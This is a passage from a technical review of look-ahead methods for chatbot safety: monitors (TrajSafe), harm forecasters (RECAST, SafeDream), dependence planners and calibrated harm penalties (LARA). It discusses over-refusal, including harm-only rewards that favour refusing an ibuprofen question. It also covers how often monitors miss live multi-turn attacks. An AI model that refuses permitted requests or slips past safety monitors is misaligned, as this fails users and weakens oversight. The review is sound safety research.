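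These methods protect users only while the developer controls how the model runs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that Saffron-1 doesn't work as a safeguard for models whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads the model can leave out the search. The same is true of best-of-N and SCOPE. Saffron-1 also needs a separate reward model for each tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so a developer who switches to a chatbot with a different tokenizer would have to retrain the reward model.

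## Does look-ahead help in other forms?

Look-ahead has helped in several other forms, but mostly in simulation, and part of the gain often had another cause. Since SCOPE, researchers have used predicted or simulated turns to train a monitor, to warn of harm, and to plan replies that counter a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

### Trying out advice during training

TrajSafe, a monitor built by Guo and colleagues, does all its branching before deployment. It has 3 billion parameters and can either stay silent or give the chatbot one of eleven kinds of instruction, from adding a caveat to refusing outright.

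During training, the monitor writes two alternative instructions after each user message, so the simulated conversation splits in two at every turn. Five turns would produce 32 conversations, but the program keeps at most 16 at each turn. Branching this way takes at most 62 chatbot replies, while 16 separate five-turn conversations would take 80.

Each finished conversation then receives a reward:

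$$R = (1-\lambda)(1-h) + \lambda s$$

Here *h* is a guard model's harm score for the whole conversation, from 0 to 1, and *s* measures how well the monitor chose the number of its interventions. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so both parts count equally. The rule for *s* depends on the user's goal, which the reward function knows but the monitor does not. If the monitor intervenes in *n* of *T* turns, then:

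- **Harmless goal:** *s* is 1 if the monitor never intervenes, and 0.3 × (*T* − *n*)/*T* otherwise.
- **Malicious goal:** *s* is 0 if the monitor never intervenes, 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and 1 − 0.3 × (*n* − 2) if it intervenes more often, with a minimum of 0.

The table applies these rules to one malicious and one harmless user, each in a conversation of five turns. The harm scores are invented.

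| User's goal | Interventions | Harm score *h* | *s* | Reward *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Malicious | 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Malicious | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Harmless | 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.49 |

With the malicious user, intervening at every turn makes the conversation slightly safer than intervening twice, but the reward falls by almost half. With the harmless user, the monitor's first intervention lowers the reward by 0.38 and each later one by only 0.03. The reward therefore strongly discourages starting to intervene in a harmless conversation, but only weakly discourages continuing.

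The reward also has two drawbacks. Suppose the chatbot refuses a malicious user without any help, and the harm score is 0.05. The monitor earns 0.475 if it doesn't intervene, but 0.975 if it gives one unnecessary instruction, so it learns to intervene even when the chatbot doesn't need help. And because the formula counts all interventions equally, adding a brief caveat for a harmless user lowers the reward as much as telling the chatbot to refuse.

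### What TrajSafe achieved

Guo and colleagues tested the monitor on HarmAmp, the source of the 132 malicious goals they used to compare single messages with conversations. They added 146 harmless scenarios that look risky. Qwen3-14B played the user and followed a written plan for each scenario.

| Chatbot | Harmful conversations, alone | With TrajSafe | Over-refusal, alone | With TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
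| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.36% | 9.85% | 8.90% | 11.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.42% | 0.76% | 21.23% | 21.92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.39% | 0.76% | 12.33% | 15.07% |

The number of harmful conversations fell from 114 to 13 for Llama and from 19 to 1 for GPT-5-mini. Each chatbot wrongly refused four more of the 146 harmless users than before. This is a small drawback, and a difference of four conversations could be partly due to chance.

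The strongest existing guard model in the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reduced Llama's rate of harmful conversations only to 29.55% and raised over-refusal to 55.48%. It read the same conversation history as TrajSafe at every turn. When it flagged something, the system gave the chatbot a fixed warning, whereas TrajSafe writes an instruction for each case. Some of TrajSafe's advantage may therefore come from giving better advice rather than from recognizing danger sooner.

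The evaluation avoids a weakness of the SCOPE experiment, which used one guard model for both planning and judging. It used a classifier called HarmAug-Guard to score harm in training and a different one, WildGuard, to grade the results. It also tested the monitor with new chatbots. In training, the monitor had advised only Llama-3.2-1B, which is smaller than the two open models in the test. The users were still simulated, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers are more varied and may find ways around the monitor.

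They also tried malicious tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark not used in training. A different LLM first turned the tasks into conversation plans. The rate of harmful conversations fell from 73.08% to 15.38% for Llama and from 38.46% to 7.69% for Qwen. All four rates are multiples of 1/52, so the test probably had 52 scenarios. The monitor seems to generalize beyond the threats in its training data, although it missed a larger share than on HarmAmp.

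The monitor had little effect on the chatbots' general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, went from 68.7% to 68.3%, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 40.3% to 40.8%. Its average on a test of following instructions over several turns stayed at 20.5%. Qwen lost 1.1 points on that last test, while a version of Qwen whose own weights were trained for safety lost 10.6. TrajSafe still intervened on about one in eight MMLU questions. Most of the lost points were in law and medicine, where the monitor sometimes treated an exam question about a patient as a real request for medical advice.

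The average time per turn rose from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds. The extra 3.3 seconds are close to SCOPE's longest planning time, though the two were measured on different hardware. TrajSafe needs only one reply from the chatbot, while SCOPE needs five drafts before it can start planning.

In one example conversation, a parent wants to hide spyware on a 16-year-old's phone. In the first and third turns, the parent asks for help with secret surveillance, and the monitor, TrajSafe, tells the chatbot to refuse. In the other three turns, the parent asks about open, consensual monitoring or how to talk to the teenager, and TrajSafe does not intervene. These decisions are sensible, but they require no foresight, because TrajSafe intervened only after the parent had asked for something harmful.

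### Forecasting harm without choosing a reply

A system can also forecast where a conversation is going without changing the chatbot's replies. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, RECAST. After every turn, it estimates whether and when the conversation will first become harmful.

RECAST converts each turn into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It combines the latest turn with recent ones and relevant older ones, and records what has changed since the previous turn. A small network then outputs four probabilities: that the first harm will come in one turn, in two turns, in three turns, or after more than three turns or never. The risk score is the sum of the first three. In the example below, a score above 0.5 triggers a warning.

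In the example, a conversation about vehicle theft, the first four turns covered theft trends and anti-theft devices, and RECAST gave a probability of 0.90 that harm would come "later or never". In the fifth turn, the user asked whether gaps between these devices left some cars exposed. That probability then dropped to 0.15, while the probability of harm rose to 0.41 for two turns ahead and 0.42 for three. The harmful answer came two turns later. RECAST's forecast also depended on earlier turns. When Lin and colleagues deleted the third turn, which linked particular cars to theft methods, the risk score after the fifth turn fell from 0.85 to 0.004.

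The program learned from 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, how conversations tend to develop before something goes wrong. It adds only about 48 milliseconds per turn because it doesn't simulate future messages.

Lin and colleagues report that RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures in advance. In the conversations where the warning came in time, it came an average of 2.41 turns before the failure. The false alarm rate was 12.3%.

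### How many alarms would be correct?

The false alarm rate is per conversation: it is the share of harmless conversations that trigger at least one warning. To see what this means in practice, suppose that one in 1,000 conversations is harmful. Out of 100,000 conversations:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 99,900 |
| Conversations with an alarm | 88 | 12,288 |

Only 88 of 12,376 alarms would be correct, or 0.7%. If harmful and harmless conversations were equally common, as in RECAST's dataset, 88% of alarms would be correct at the same two error rates. With the warning threshold raised to 0.7, RECAST catches 85.7% of failures with a false alarm rate of 9.8%, but still fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

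This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary chats. Lin and colleagues made their harmless conversations by rewriting harmful ones, keeping the topics and much of the vocabulary, so that RECAST couldn't rely on keywords. Conversations about recipes or homework should set off far fewer false alarms. But even if the false-alarm rate were 1%, only about 8% of alarms would be correct.

The false alarm rate was 5.3% for conversations of up to three turns and 19.3% for those of eight or more, presumably in part because every turn is another chance for a false alarm.

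How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after one. If the program ends the chat, it would cut short about one in eight harmless conversations like those in the test. If the chatbot only asks what the user is trying to do, most people would hardly notice.

Lin and colleagues tested the stricter response against live attacks by ending the conversation at the first warning. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. If RECAST had warned in time of 88.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the rate would have fallen to about 8%, but it stopped only about 36% of them. It stopped 41% of those whose type had appeared in its training data and 32% of the rest, so unfamiliar attacks explain only part of the shortfall. The 88.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well RECAST would protect a chatbot under attack.

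### Planning over a user's growing dependence

SCOPE's guard model has no category for emotional dependence, so SCOPE can't plan to avoid it. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, made dependence the thing to avoid. Their planner chooses one of five response strategies, and an LLM then writes a reply to match. The strategies and their helpfulness scores are:

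- reinforcing companionship (1.00)
- validating the user neutrally (0.80)
- staying on task (0.60)
- challenging the user's claims (0.45)
- redirecting the user to other people (0.25)

The most helpful strategy by this measure is also the one most likely to increase dependence.

**The hidden stage.** The planner assumes that a user is always at one of five stages:

0. The user treats the chatbot as a tool.
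1. The user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
2. The user adapts their behavior to its perceived social role.
3. The user's emotional attachment extends into daily life.
4. The chatbot displaces the user's human relationships.

Only stage 4 counts as harm. No message reveals the stage for certain, so the planner keeps a probability for each one and updates it from four cues in the user's messages, such as the disclosure of something personal and painful. For example, suppose the planner gives stage 1 a probability of 60% and stage 2 a probability of 40%. If this cue appears in 20% of messages at stage 1 and 60% at stage 2, seeing it raises the probability of stage 2 to 0.24 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 67%. (These numbers are invented.)

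**The candidate user models.** A user model gives the probability that a user moves from one stage to another after each strategy. Because people differ, the planner uses three models for each user. Their parameters lie within 25% of a standard profile, and each model uses a different small LLM to detect the cues.

**The worst-case bound.** A plan, ρ, is a sequence of strategies for the next few turns. It is acceptable only if

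$$\min_{\theta}\ \Pr_{\theta}\bigl(\text{no harmful stage within } L \text{ turns} \mid \rho\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

where θ stands for one of the three user models. Picano and Niyato set *L* to eight turns and tried several values of δ, the highest acceptable risk. Suppose δ is 5% and the chances of staying safe under the three models are 98%, 97% and 94%. The average is above 96%, but the planner rejects the plan because the worst case is below 95%.

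Plans cover two to seven turns, but the bound covers eight. For the remaining turns, the calculation assumes that the chatbot falls back on the most protective strategy and keeps redirecting the user to other people. The chatbot may use a strategy now if at least one acceptable plan begins with it. It carries out only the first step of a plan, then plans again after the user's next message.

The guarantee holds only if the real user behaves like one of the three models. The 5% limit also applies to each turn separately, so it doesn't cap the risk over a whole conversation.

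When several strategies pass the check, the planner gives each acceptable plan a weight that grows with its helpfulness and its chance of staying safe. It then adds up the weights of all plans that begin with the same strategy. If one strategy begins three plans with weights of 10, 1 and 1, and another begins three with weights of 5 each, the totals are 12 and 15. The planner picks the second strategy because it leaves more good options open. Since there are 78,125 possible seven-turn plans, a neural network learns to estimate these totals in advance.

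### When does planning over dependence help?

Picano and Niyato ran 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns for each method. The table shows how many reached stage 4 when δ was 5%. The filter with memory uses the whole conversation to estimate the current stage, but checks the risk of reaching stage 4 only for the next turn. The myopic planner applies the same worst-case bound as the full planner and then picks the most helpful strategy that passes.

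| Setting | Full planner | Filter with memory | Myopic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fallback, 2-turn plans | 2.67% | 3.33% | 6.33% |
| Strong fallback, 7-turn plans | 0.17% | 0.50% | 6.33% |
| Weaker fallback, 2-turn plans | 2.67% | 17.83% | 7.83% |
| Weaker fallback, 7-turn plans | 0.17% | 9.00% | 7.83% |

The full planner and the filter had nearly the same average helpfulness in every row. When redirecting users to other people worked well, their harm rates showed no statistically reliable difference. When redirecting worked less well, the filter allowed far more harm. With seven-turn plans, 54 of its 600 conversations reached stage 4, compared with one for the full planner.

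The difference comes from the stages. If users move up one stage at a time, the chance of reaching stage 4 on the next turn is zero for anyone at stage 2 or below. A filter that considers only this chance has no basis for caution until it estimates that the user may be at stage 3. That is soon enough only if a protective reply can easily bring the user back.

Longer plans also helped. With the weaker fallback, going from two to seven turns reduced harm from 2.67% to 0.17%, while average helpfulness barely changed, from 0.625 to 0.619. One likely reason is that a two-turn plan assumes the chatbot will use the fallback for the next six turns. In practice the chatbot is less cautious than that, because it plans again at every turn and looks for something more helpful.

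All of these outcomes, including "stage 4", describe simulated users, not real users. Picano and Niyato took some of the simulation's numbers from research on real conversations. For example, a reply that reinforces companionship makes moving up a stage 7.4 times as likely as a neutral reply does. But they found no published figure for the chance of moving up after a neutral reply, so they assumed it was 6% before adjusting for the individual. They used 177 real messages from WildChat only to check how well LLMs detect the cues.

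Even in the simulation, the planner's best estimate of the user's stage was wrong in 44% of turns with two-turn plans and the strong fallback. It still kept harm low, but its three user models were all variations on the profiles that described the simulated users, and a real person could differ from all three. The results therefore suggest that if dependence develops roughly as simulated and is hard to reverse, planning several turns ahead prevents more harm than reacting to the current stage.

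### Which gains come from looking ahead?

A system that looks ahead can do well for other reasons, such as more training or a better classifier, so the most informative comparison removes only the look-ahead. The studies differ in how closely they follow this design.

Guo and colleagues trained a version of TrajSafe without branching. With Llama as the chatbot, 20.45% of malicious conversations were harmful with this version, 9.85% with the full version, and 40.91% with a monitor trained only on examples. With GPT-5-mini, the rate was 3.03% without branching and 0.76% with it, but those are only four conversations and one, too few to show much.

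The Llama result is good evidence for branching, but it doesn't isolate the effect of look-ahead. The standard training method that Guo and colleagues used for comparison also runs whole conversations, so the monitor trained without branching presumably learned from later turns too. It lacked comparisons between different pieces of advice at the same point in a conversation. When two conversations share a beginning, a difference in outcome is more likely to come from the advice than from what the user happened to write. To measure the effect of look-ahead, Guo and colleagues could train another monitor with the same branching but a reward that scores only the chatbot's next reply.

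RECAST's closest test of look-ahead varied how many turns it forecast. A version that forecast only one turn ahead caught 83.3% of failures with a false alarm rate of 18.2%, both worse than the three-turn version. Forecasting five turns ahead made the predicted timing less accurate and brought little further benefit. But forecasting lost its advantage when Lin and colleagues used it to stop attacks. THRD, a defense that judges the conversation so far without forecasting, reduced the attack success rate to 45.7%, almost the same as RECAST's 45.9%. Combining RECAST with a guard model lowered it to 40.4%, so forecasts may be more useful as an addition to ordinary checks than as a replacement.

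In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove look-ahead more directly. SafeDream reads the chatbot's internal state and keeps a running total of the risk. If the total is high but not yet high enough for an alarm, a small network simulates sixteen three-turn futures. In eight, the user sends messages from known attacks, and in the other eight the messages are harmless. If the two groups end with very different risk totals, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

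| Version of SafeDream | Average lead before the first harmful answer | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 turns | 7.9% |
| Without imagined futures | 0.53 turns | 10.2% |
| Imagining only attacks | 1.01 turns | 25.6% |

Using imagined futures roughly doubled the lead time. The last row also matters for any planner that simulates users, because many harmless conversations look dangerous if the simulated users always attack.

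However, the comparison doesn't seem to isolate the effect of imagined futures. Under the published decision rule, they can only add alarms to those triggered by the running total. Removing imagined futures should therefore lower the false alarm rate or leave it unchanged, but the rate rose. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the alarm threshold or the part that scores risk, which Yan and colleagues normally train partly on imagined futures. That change may also explain some of the difference in lead time.

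Picano and Niyato's myopic planner offers a cleaner comparison because it differs from the full planner only in how it ranks the strategies that pass the safety check. With seven-turn plans and the weaker fallback, considering later turns in the ranking reduced harm from 7.83% to 0.17% and raised average helpfulness from 0.592 to 0.619. The comparison understates the value of look-ahead, because both planners use a safety check that already looks eight turns ahead. Its weakness is that all the users are simulated.

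The best test of look-ahead against real outcomes uses conversations between people. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) studies how to warn in advance that a discussion on Change My View, a Reddit debate forum, will end in a personal attack. The existing system estimates the risk after each comment and warns once it passes a threshold. The paper adds a step before the warning. An LLM writes ten possible next comments, and the system waits if more than seven of them would bring the risk back below the threshold.

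| Method | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Attacks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| Waiting when the simulated comments are calm | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Waiting at random | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| Existing system with a higher threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |

Waiting reduced false alarms but increased missed attacks. Half of the test discussions ended in an attack, so the two effects cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same. On a forum where calm discussions far outnumber hostile ones, the drop in false alarms would outweigh the extra missed attacks.

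The last two rows show how much of this comes from the simulated comments. A higher threshold produced the same false alarm rate as look-ahead but caught 1.6 percentage points fewer attacks, even though Kim and colleagues chose it with access to the test data. Random waiting also did worse than look-ahead. So look-ahead brought a real but modest improvement.

The simulated comments helped the system decide when to wait, but they did not improve its risk estimate. When Kim and colleagues had the system warn based on the average risk across the ten simulated comments, the false alarm rate rose to 36.2% and accuracy fell slightly.

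People seem to wait in a similar way. Nine volunteers read some of the same discussions one comment at a time and decided when to warn. In their second round, their false alarm rate was 15.6%, compared with 36.2% for the existing system on the same discussions, and their accuracy was similar. They raised fewer false alarms even though, on average, they warned at a lower estimated risk than the system did. They tended to hold back when the tension was about to ease.

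## What does safer planning cost in helpfulness and length?

The SCOPE experiments don't show how safer planning affects helpfulness or length, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure helpfulness, and they tested harmfulness and length in separate runs. Other work suggests that the effect depends largely on the reward. A planner that only minimizes harm gets no extra reward for answering a question, while training that also rewards usefulness has made replies both safer and more helpful.

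### Three kinds of length

"Length" can mean the length of the assistant's reply, of the user's reply, or of the whole conversation, and one can increase while another decreases. For example, a chatbot that answers fully in one long reply may get a short "thanks" that ends the chat, while one that gives half an answer may get several more messages.

SCOPE's second reward is the total number of tokens in the user's messages. Chen and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for engagement. They add that many LLM providers charge by the token, so longer messages can also bring in more money. Every test conversation had five turns, so the results can't show whether people would stay in the chat longer. The prompts also told both the chatbot and the simulated user to keep their replies short.

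### Planning for longer user messages

Averaged over their main test, Chen and colleagues report that users wrote about 150 more tokens per conversation with SCOPE. They give exact figures for the DailyDialog openings, again as differences from random choice:

| Method | Gain in length of user messages |
|---|---|
| 0-step greedy | −72 ± 7.5 |
| 1-step greedy | 37 ± 10 |
| SCOPE, 2 seconds | 122 ± 12 |
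| SCOPE, 2.5 seconds | 131 ± 15 |
| SCOPE, 3 seconds | 148 ± 15 |

A gain of 148 tokens over five turns is about 30 tokens per message, or a little over 20 English words. SCOPE's lead over 1-step greedy is 111 tokens. Even if the ± figures are standard errors, this lead is about six standard errors, so the length result is much clearer than the harmfulness result.

In the first row, 0-step greedy has no user answer to measure, so it picks the longest draft, on the assumption that a long reply will draw a long answer. Users instead wrote 72 fewer tokens than they did after randomly chosen replies. Chen and colleagues don't explain this, but a long reply may leave the user with less to add. The row therefore compares SCOPE with a method based on a poor assumption. A fairer greedy method would use a small network to predict the length of the user's next message after each draft.

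1-step greedy did better than random choice on length but not on harmfulness. This fits the suspicion that its simulated user messages were too polite to predict harmful ones, since politeness matters less for predicting how much someone will write.

In one of the test openings, the user asks for the chatbot's favorite Hollywood actor and actress. All five drafts name two stars. SCOPE gave its highest value, 3.44, to a draft that opens with "That's a tough one!" and then praises both actors. It gave its lowest, 2.93, to a plain sentence naming the same two people. 1-step greedy ranked that plain sentence first. The two drafts contain almost the same information, so the planner was choosing between styles here.

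### Is a longer message a sign of a better conversation?

Chen and colleagues checked their measure of engagement by counting users' questions. Users asked 3.31 questions per conversation with SCOPE and 2.99 with random choice, a difference of about one question every three conversations. Chen and colleagues report no margins of error for these counts. With 1-step greedy, users wrote longer messages but asked slightly fewer questions (2.95) than with random choice, so the two measures don't always rise together.

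Neither measure shows that the user benefited. If someone asks how to reset a router, a good answer would get a "thanks", while a bad one would get a paragraph about everything that still doesn't work, perhaps with two questions, and so score better on both measures. Simulated users also have no real problem to solve, and they can't leave when satisfied because the number of turns is fixed.

Engagement can also conflict with safety. In Picano and Niyato's simulation, the strategy with the highest helpfulness score was the most likely to increase dependence. A lonely person who writes longer and longer messages to a chatbot may be someone it should encourage to call a friend. Adding SCOPE's length reward to its harmfulness reward could therefore make this problem worse.

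Chen and colleagues could get a first estimate of the trade-off from the conversations they have already generated, by counting the user's tokens in those planned for harmlessness and using Llama Guard 2 to score those planned for length. If the conversations planned for length had worse safety scores than those with randomly chosen replies, planning for length would measurably reduce safety.

### Do guard models prefer short text?

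A harmfulness reward could affect length directly if the guard model gave longer text higher harmfulness scores. The planner would then select short replies, and replies that lead to short answers, even when the content was equally safe. There seems to be no published test of this for Llama Guard 2, and the evidence from other safety classifiers is mixed.

*TRACE* (2026) compares two detectors that check a reply repeatedly while the chatbot is writing it. On one benchmark, S-Eval, most of the false alarms from both detectors came from the longest fifth of the safe replies. Repeated checking makes this likely. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, a 100-token reply would cause one about 10% of the time and a 500-token reply about 39% of the time. The result may not apply to SCOPE, which uses Llama Guard 2 to score the whole text once.

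*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared refusals and found little sign that length affected their harm scores. Short standard refusals averaged 17 words and longer, explanatory ones 71 words, but both groups had an average harm score of 1.09, where 1 is the safest score. Across all 998 refusals, longer ones scored slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.21. However, 96.3% of the refusals had the safest possible score, which left little variation to explain. The researchers didn't vary the length of otherwise identical replies, so they couldn't isolate the effect of length.

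A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and miss a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) warns that a detector will miss very short ones if it waits for a long run of suspicious tokens. For example, a bare "yes" can be dangerous when a user asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. Such answers are rare in most test sets, so a detector that misses them can still score well overall.

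Developers could test their own guard model by adding harmless sentences to harmless conversations. If the scores got worse, the planner would be shortening replies without making them safer.

### Why a harm score alone favors refusals

Even a guard model that ignores length doesn't measure whether a reply is useful. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen they can take for a headache. The guard model may give a specific answer a worse score because it contains medical advice. The numbers below are invented.

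| Draft | Harm in the reply | Expected later harm | Total harm | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual limit and warns who should avoid the drug | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Tells the user to read the package and ask a pharmacist | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Declines to discuss medicines | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Both 0-step greedy and a planner would choose the refusal. Look-ahead favors the refusal further because the user may then drop the subject, leaving little to go wrong in later turns. If the user then guesses the dose and takes too much, the guard model can't detect it because it happens outside the conversation.

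The labels used to train safety models may add to this preference. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for misleading shortcuts in data for text classifiers, lists wording that predicts which reply is labeled better in a set of safety comparisons. Replies that opened with an apology or refusal were preferred 78% of the time, and replies with apologetic words 89% of the time. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since declining is often the right response to a harmful request, but a model trained on them may learn to reward apologetic wording instead of good judgment.

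SCOPE's experiment probably understated the problem, because its permissive prompt is likely to have produced few refusals for the planner to choose.

Rewards don't have to work this way. TrajSafe's discourages unnecessary interventions, and the monitor caused only a small rise in over-refusal.

### A weighted sum or a cap on harm

The simplest way to include usefulness is to subtract a multiple of the harm score from it. The multiplier, λ (lambda), is the price of harm, and has nothing to do with the λ in SCOPE's search formula. For the three ibuprofen drafts, usefulness minus λ times total harm is:

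| Draft | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific answer | **0.78** | 0.30 | −1.50 |
| General advice | 0.55 | **0.35** | −0.40 |
| Refusal | 0.09 | 0.05 | **−0.10** |

Each weight leads to a different choice, shown in bold. A developer can't determine the right weight from the formula alone, and it depends on the units of both scores.

A developer can instead set a cap on harm and choose the most useful draft below it. With a cap of 0.15, the chatbot gives the specific answer; with 0.10, it gives the general advice; and with 0.03, it refuses. Developers may find it easier to decide how much harm is acceptable than how much usefulness a unit of harm is worth.

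The two rules differ most when a harmful reply is very useful. Suppose one draft scores 1.00 for usefulness and 0.40 for harm, while another scores 0.50 and 0.08. With λ at 1, the weighted sum favors the first draft, by 0.60 to 0.42. A cap of 0.10 on harm rules out the first draft however useful it is. But the cap treats harm scores of 0.00 and 0.10 the same, and it leaves the chatbot without a reply if every draft exceeds it.

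A developer can also cap the average harm over many replies. This rule is looser, since a reply with a harm of 0.12 is acceptable if another has only 0.02. It also allows a rare disaster if the other replies are mild enough, a weakness that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* acknowledges.

### How LARA sets the price of harm

For a cap on the average, the two approaches are closely linked. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a price at which the weighted sum leads to the most helpful behavior that still respects the cap. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, finds this price, so the developer sets only the cap. The full problem is

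$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$$

Here π is the rule for choosing replies, *r* is a helpfulness score, *c* is a harm score, and τ (tau) is the cap on average harm. The term with *D* measures how far the new rule departs from the original chatbot's behavior, π_ref. β sets how much that departure counts. Without this term, the method could favor odd replies that happen to score well.

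LARA replaces the constraint with a price, which mathematicians call a dual variable, and scores each reply by

$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda c$$

For a given λ, the best rule multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*r*_λ/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to write reply A, with a helpfulness of 2 and a harm score of 1, and reply B, with a helpfulness of 1 and a harm score of −1. (Negative harm scores mean that the reply is fairly safe.) With β at 1, three possible prices give:

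| Price λ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | −0.46 |

If the cap on average harmfulness is 0, the right penalty weight is 0.5. With a lower weight, the replies are too harmful on average, and with a higher one, the chatbot is less helpful because it is safer than the developer asked for.

Raising the penalty for harm never raises the average harm, so a program can find the right penalty by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The researchers did this with 2,000 calibration prompts and 20 replies to each. In case those prompts were unrepresentative, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used a penalty near the top of the range of results.

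### The price rises steeply

The researchers tried several caps with Llama-3.2-3B, a small chatbot, drafting 20 replies per prompt and picking the one with the highest *r*_λ. This is best-of-N selection with a new score. Lower numbers mean less harm:

| Cap on average harm | Price λ | Average harm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
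| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The loosest cap in the table doesn't reduce helpfulness, because choosing the most helpful draft already keeps the average harmfulness score low enough. As the cap tightens, the chatbot loses more helpfulness for each further point of harm it avoids. It gives up roughly 0.6 points of helpfulness for the last point of harm avoided at a cap of −4.00, but more than 17 at −4.50. No loss of helpfulness is enough to meet a cap of −5.00, because a selector can't choose replies safer than the chatbot's safest drafts.

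These figures are the best evidence here of how much helpfulness is lost to safety, and they suggest that moderate caps reduce it only a little while extreme ones reduce it a great deal. However, the points come from reward models, so they don't measure how much worse off users would be. The prompts were also all single-turn requests.

### Why best-of-N came out ahead

The main comparison used Llama-3.2-3B with the cap at −4 and 1,024 test prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset. The researchers scored helpfulness and harm with two reward models they hadn't trained. Best-of-20 with LARA's harm penalty had the best balance of the two among the methods that don't change the chatbot's weights. Safe RLHF, which retrains the chatbot, did better still. When the harm penalty was zero, the chosen replies were highly harmful. Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 2 made them much less helpful but only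 slightly safer.

The other methods that leave the weights alone used the score to influence each token, and all of them wrote less helpful replies than the chatbot did without any safety method, although the replies were safer. There are two likely reasons:

- **The price is exact only for complete replies.** To apply it correctly to the next token, a program would have to consider every way the reply could continue, which is impossible in practice. Methods that work token by token therefore use an approximation.
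- **Unfinished text is hard to score.** ARGS applies a reward model trained on complete replies to fragments. PARGS trains on fragments but assumes that each has the same label as the reply it came from, so a harmless opening sentence can count as harmful. A third method, CD-Q, predicts the reward that the finished reply will get, and it did better than the other two in a second evaluation with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

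Best-of-N avoids both problems by scoring only complete replies. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that best-of-N beat ordinary searches within a reply, though in their case the difference came mostly from the amount of computing.

The GPT-4o-mini evaluation also raises a doubt about LARA, because the judge's ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with the penalty for harm. The researchers point out that the judge seemed to confuse helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. That explanation is reasonable, but the differences may also have been too small for a general reader to notice. Human ratings could settle this.

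A planner could use the same kind of score. Chen and colleagues stress that SCOPE works with any reward, so a developer could score each turn by its measured helpfulness minus λ times its harm, and calibrate λ on simulated conversations. The calibration should use no more drafts per message than the planner will have, which is only five for SCOPE, because LARA's λ becomes too high if the chatbot later has fewer drafts. If the simulated users were too polite, the planner would keep harm under the cap in simulation but exceed the cap with real people.

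### Rewarding answers that are safe and useful

A well-chosen harmfulness penalty helps only if at least one draft is both safe and useful, and that depends on how developers train the chatbot. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), developers increasingly train chatbots to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

OpenAI's version is called safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that older training taught the model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. In the newer method, the reward is based on the reply instead. The penalty is larger for severe harm than for mild harm, and the model earns reward for helping the user directly or indirectly, such as by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. A model asked about a toxic chemical could then explain how to store it safely without explaining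 how to make it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which had this training, was safer than its older model o3 on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Its mistakes were also less severe, and its replies were much more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, though OpenAI says that controlled experiments also supported the method. Attention to severity would be useful in a planner too, but Llama Guard 2's score doesn't account for it.

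For conversations of several turns, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, trained chatbots that read images as well as text. A second model played the user, adapting its attacks to the chatbot's replies, and scored each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness. A weighted sum of the three gives the reward *r* for a turn. The reward for the whole conversation then combines the worst turn with the average:

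$$R = w \min_t r_t + (1-w)\,\bar r$$

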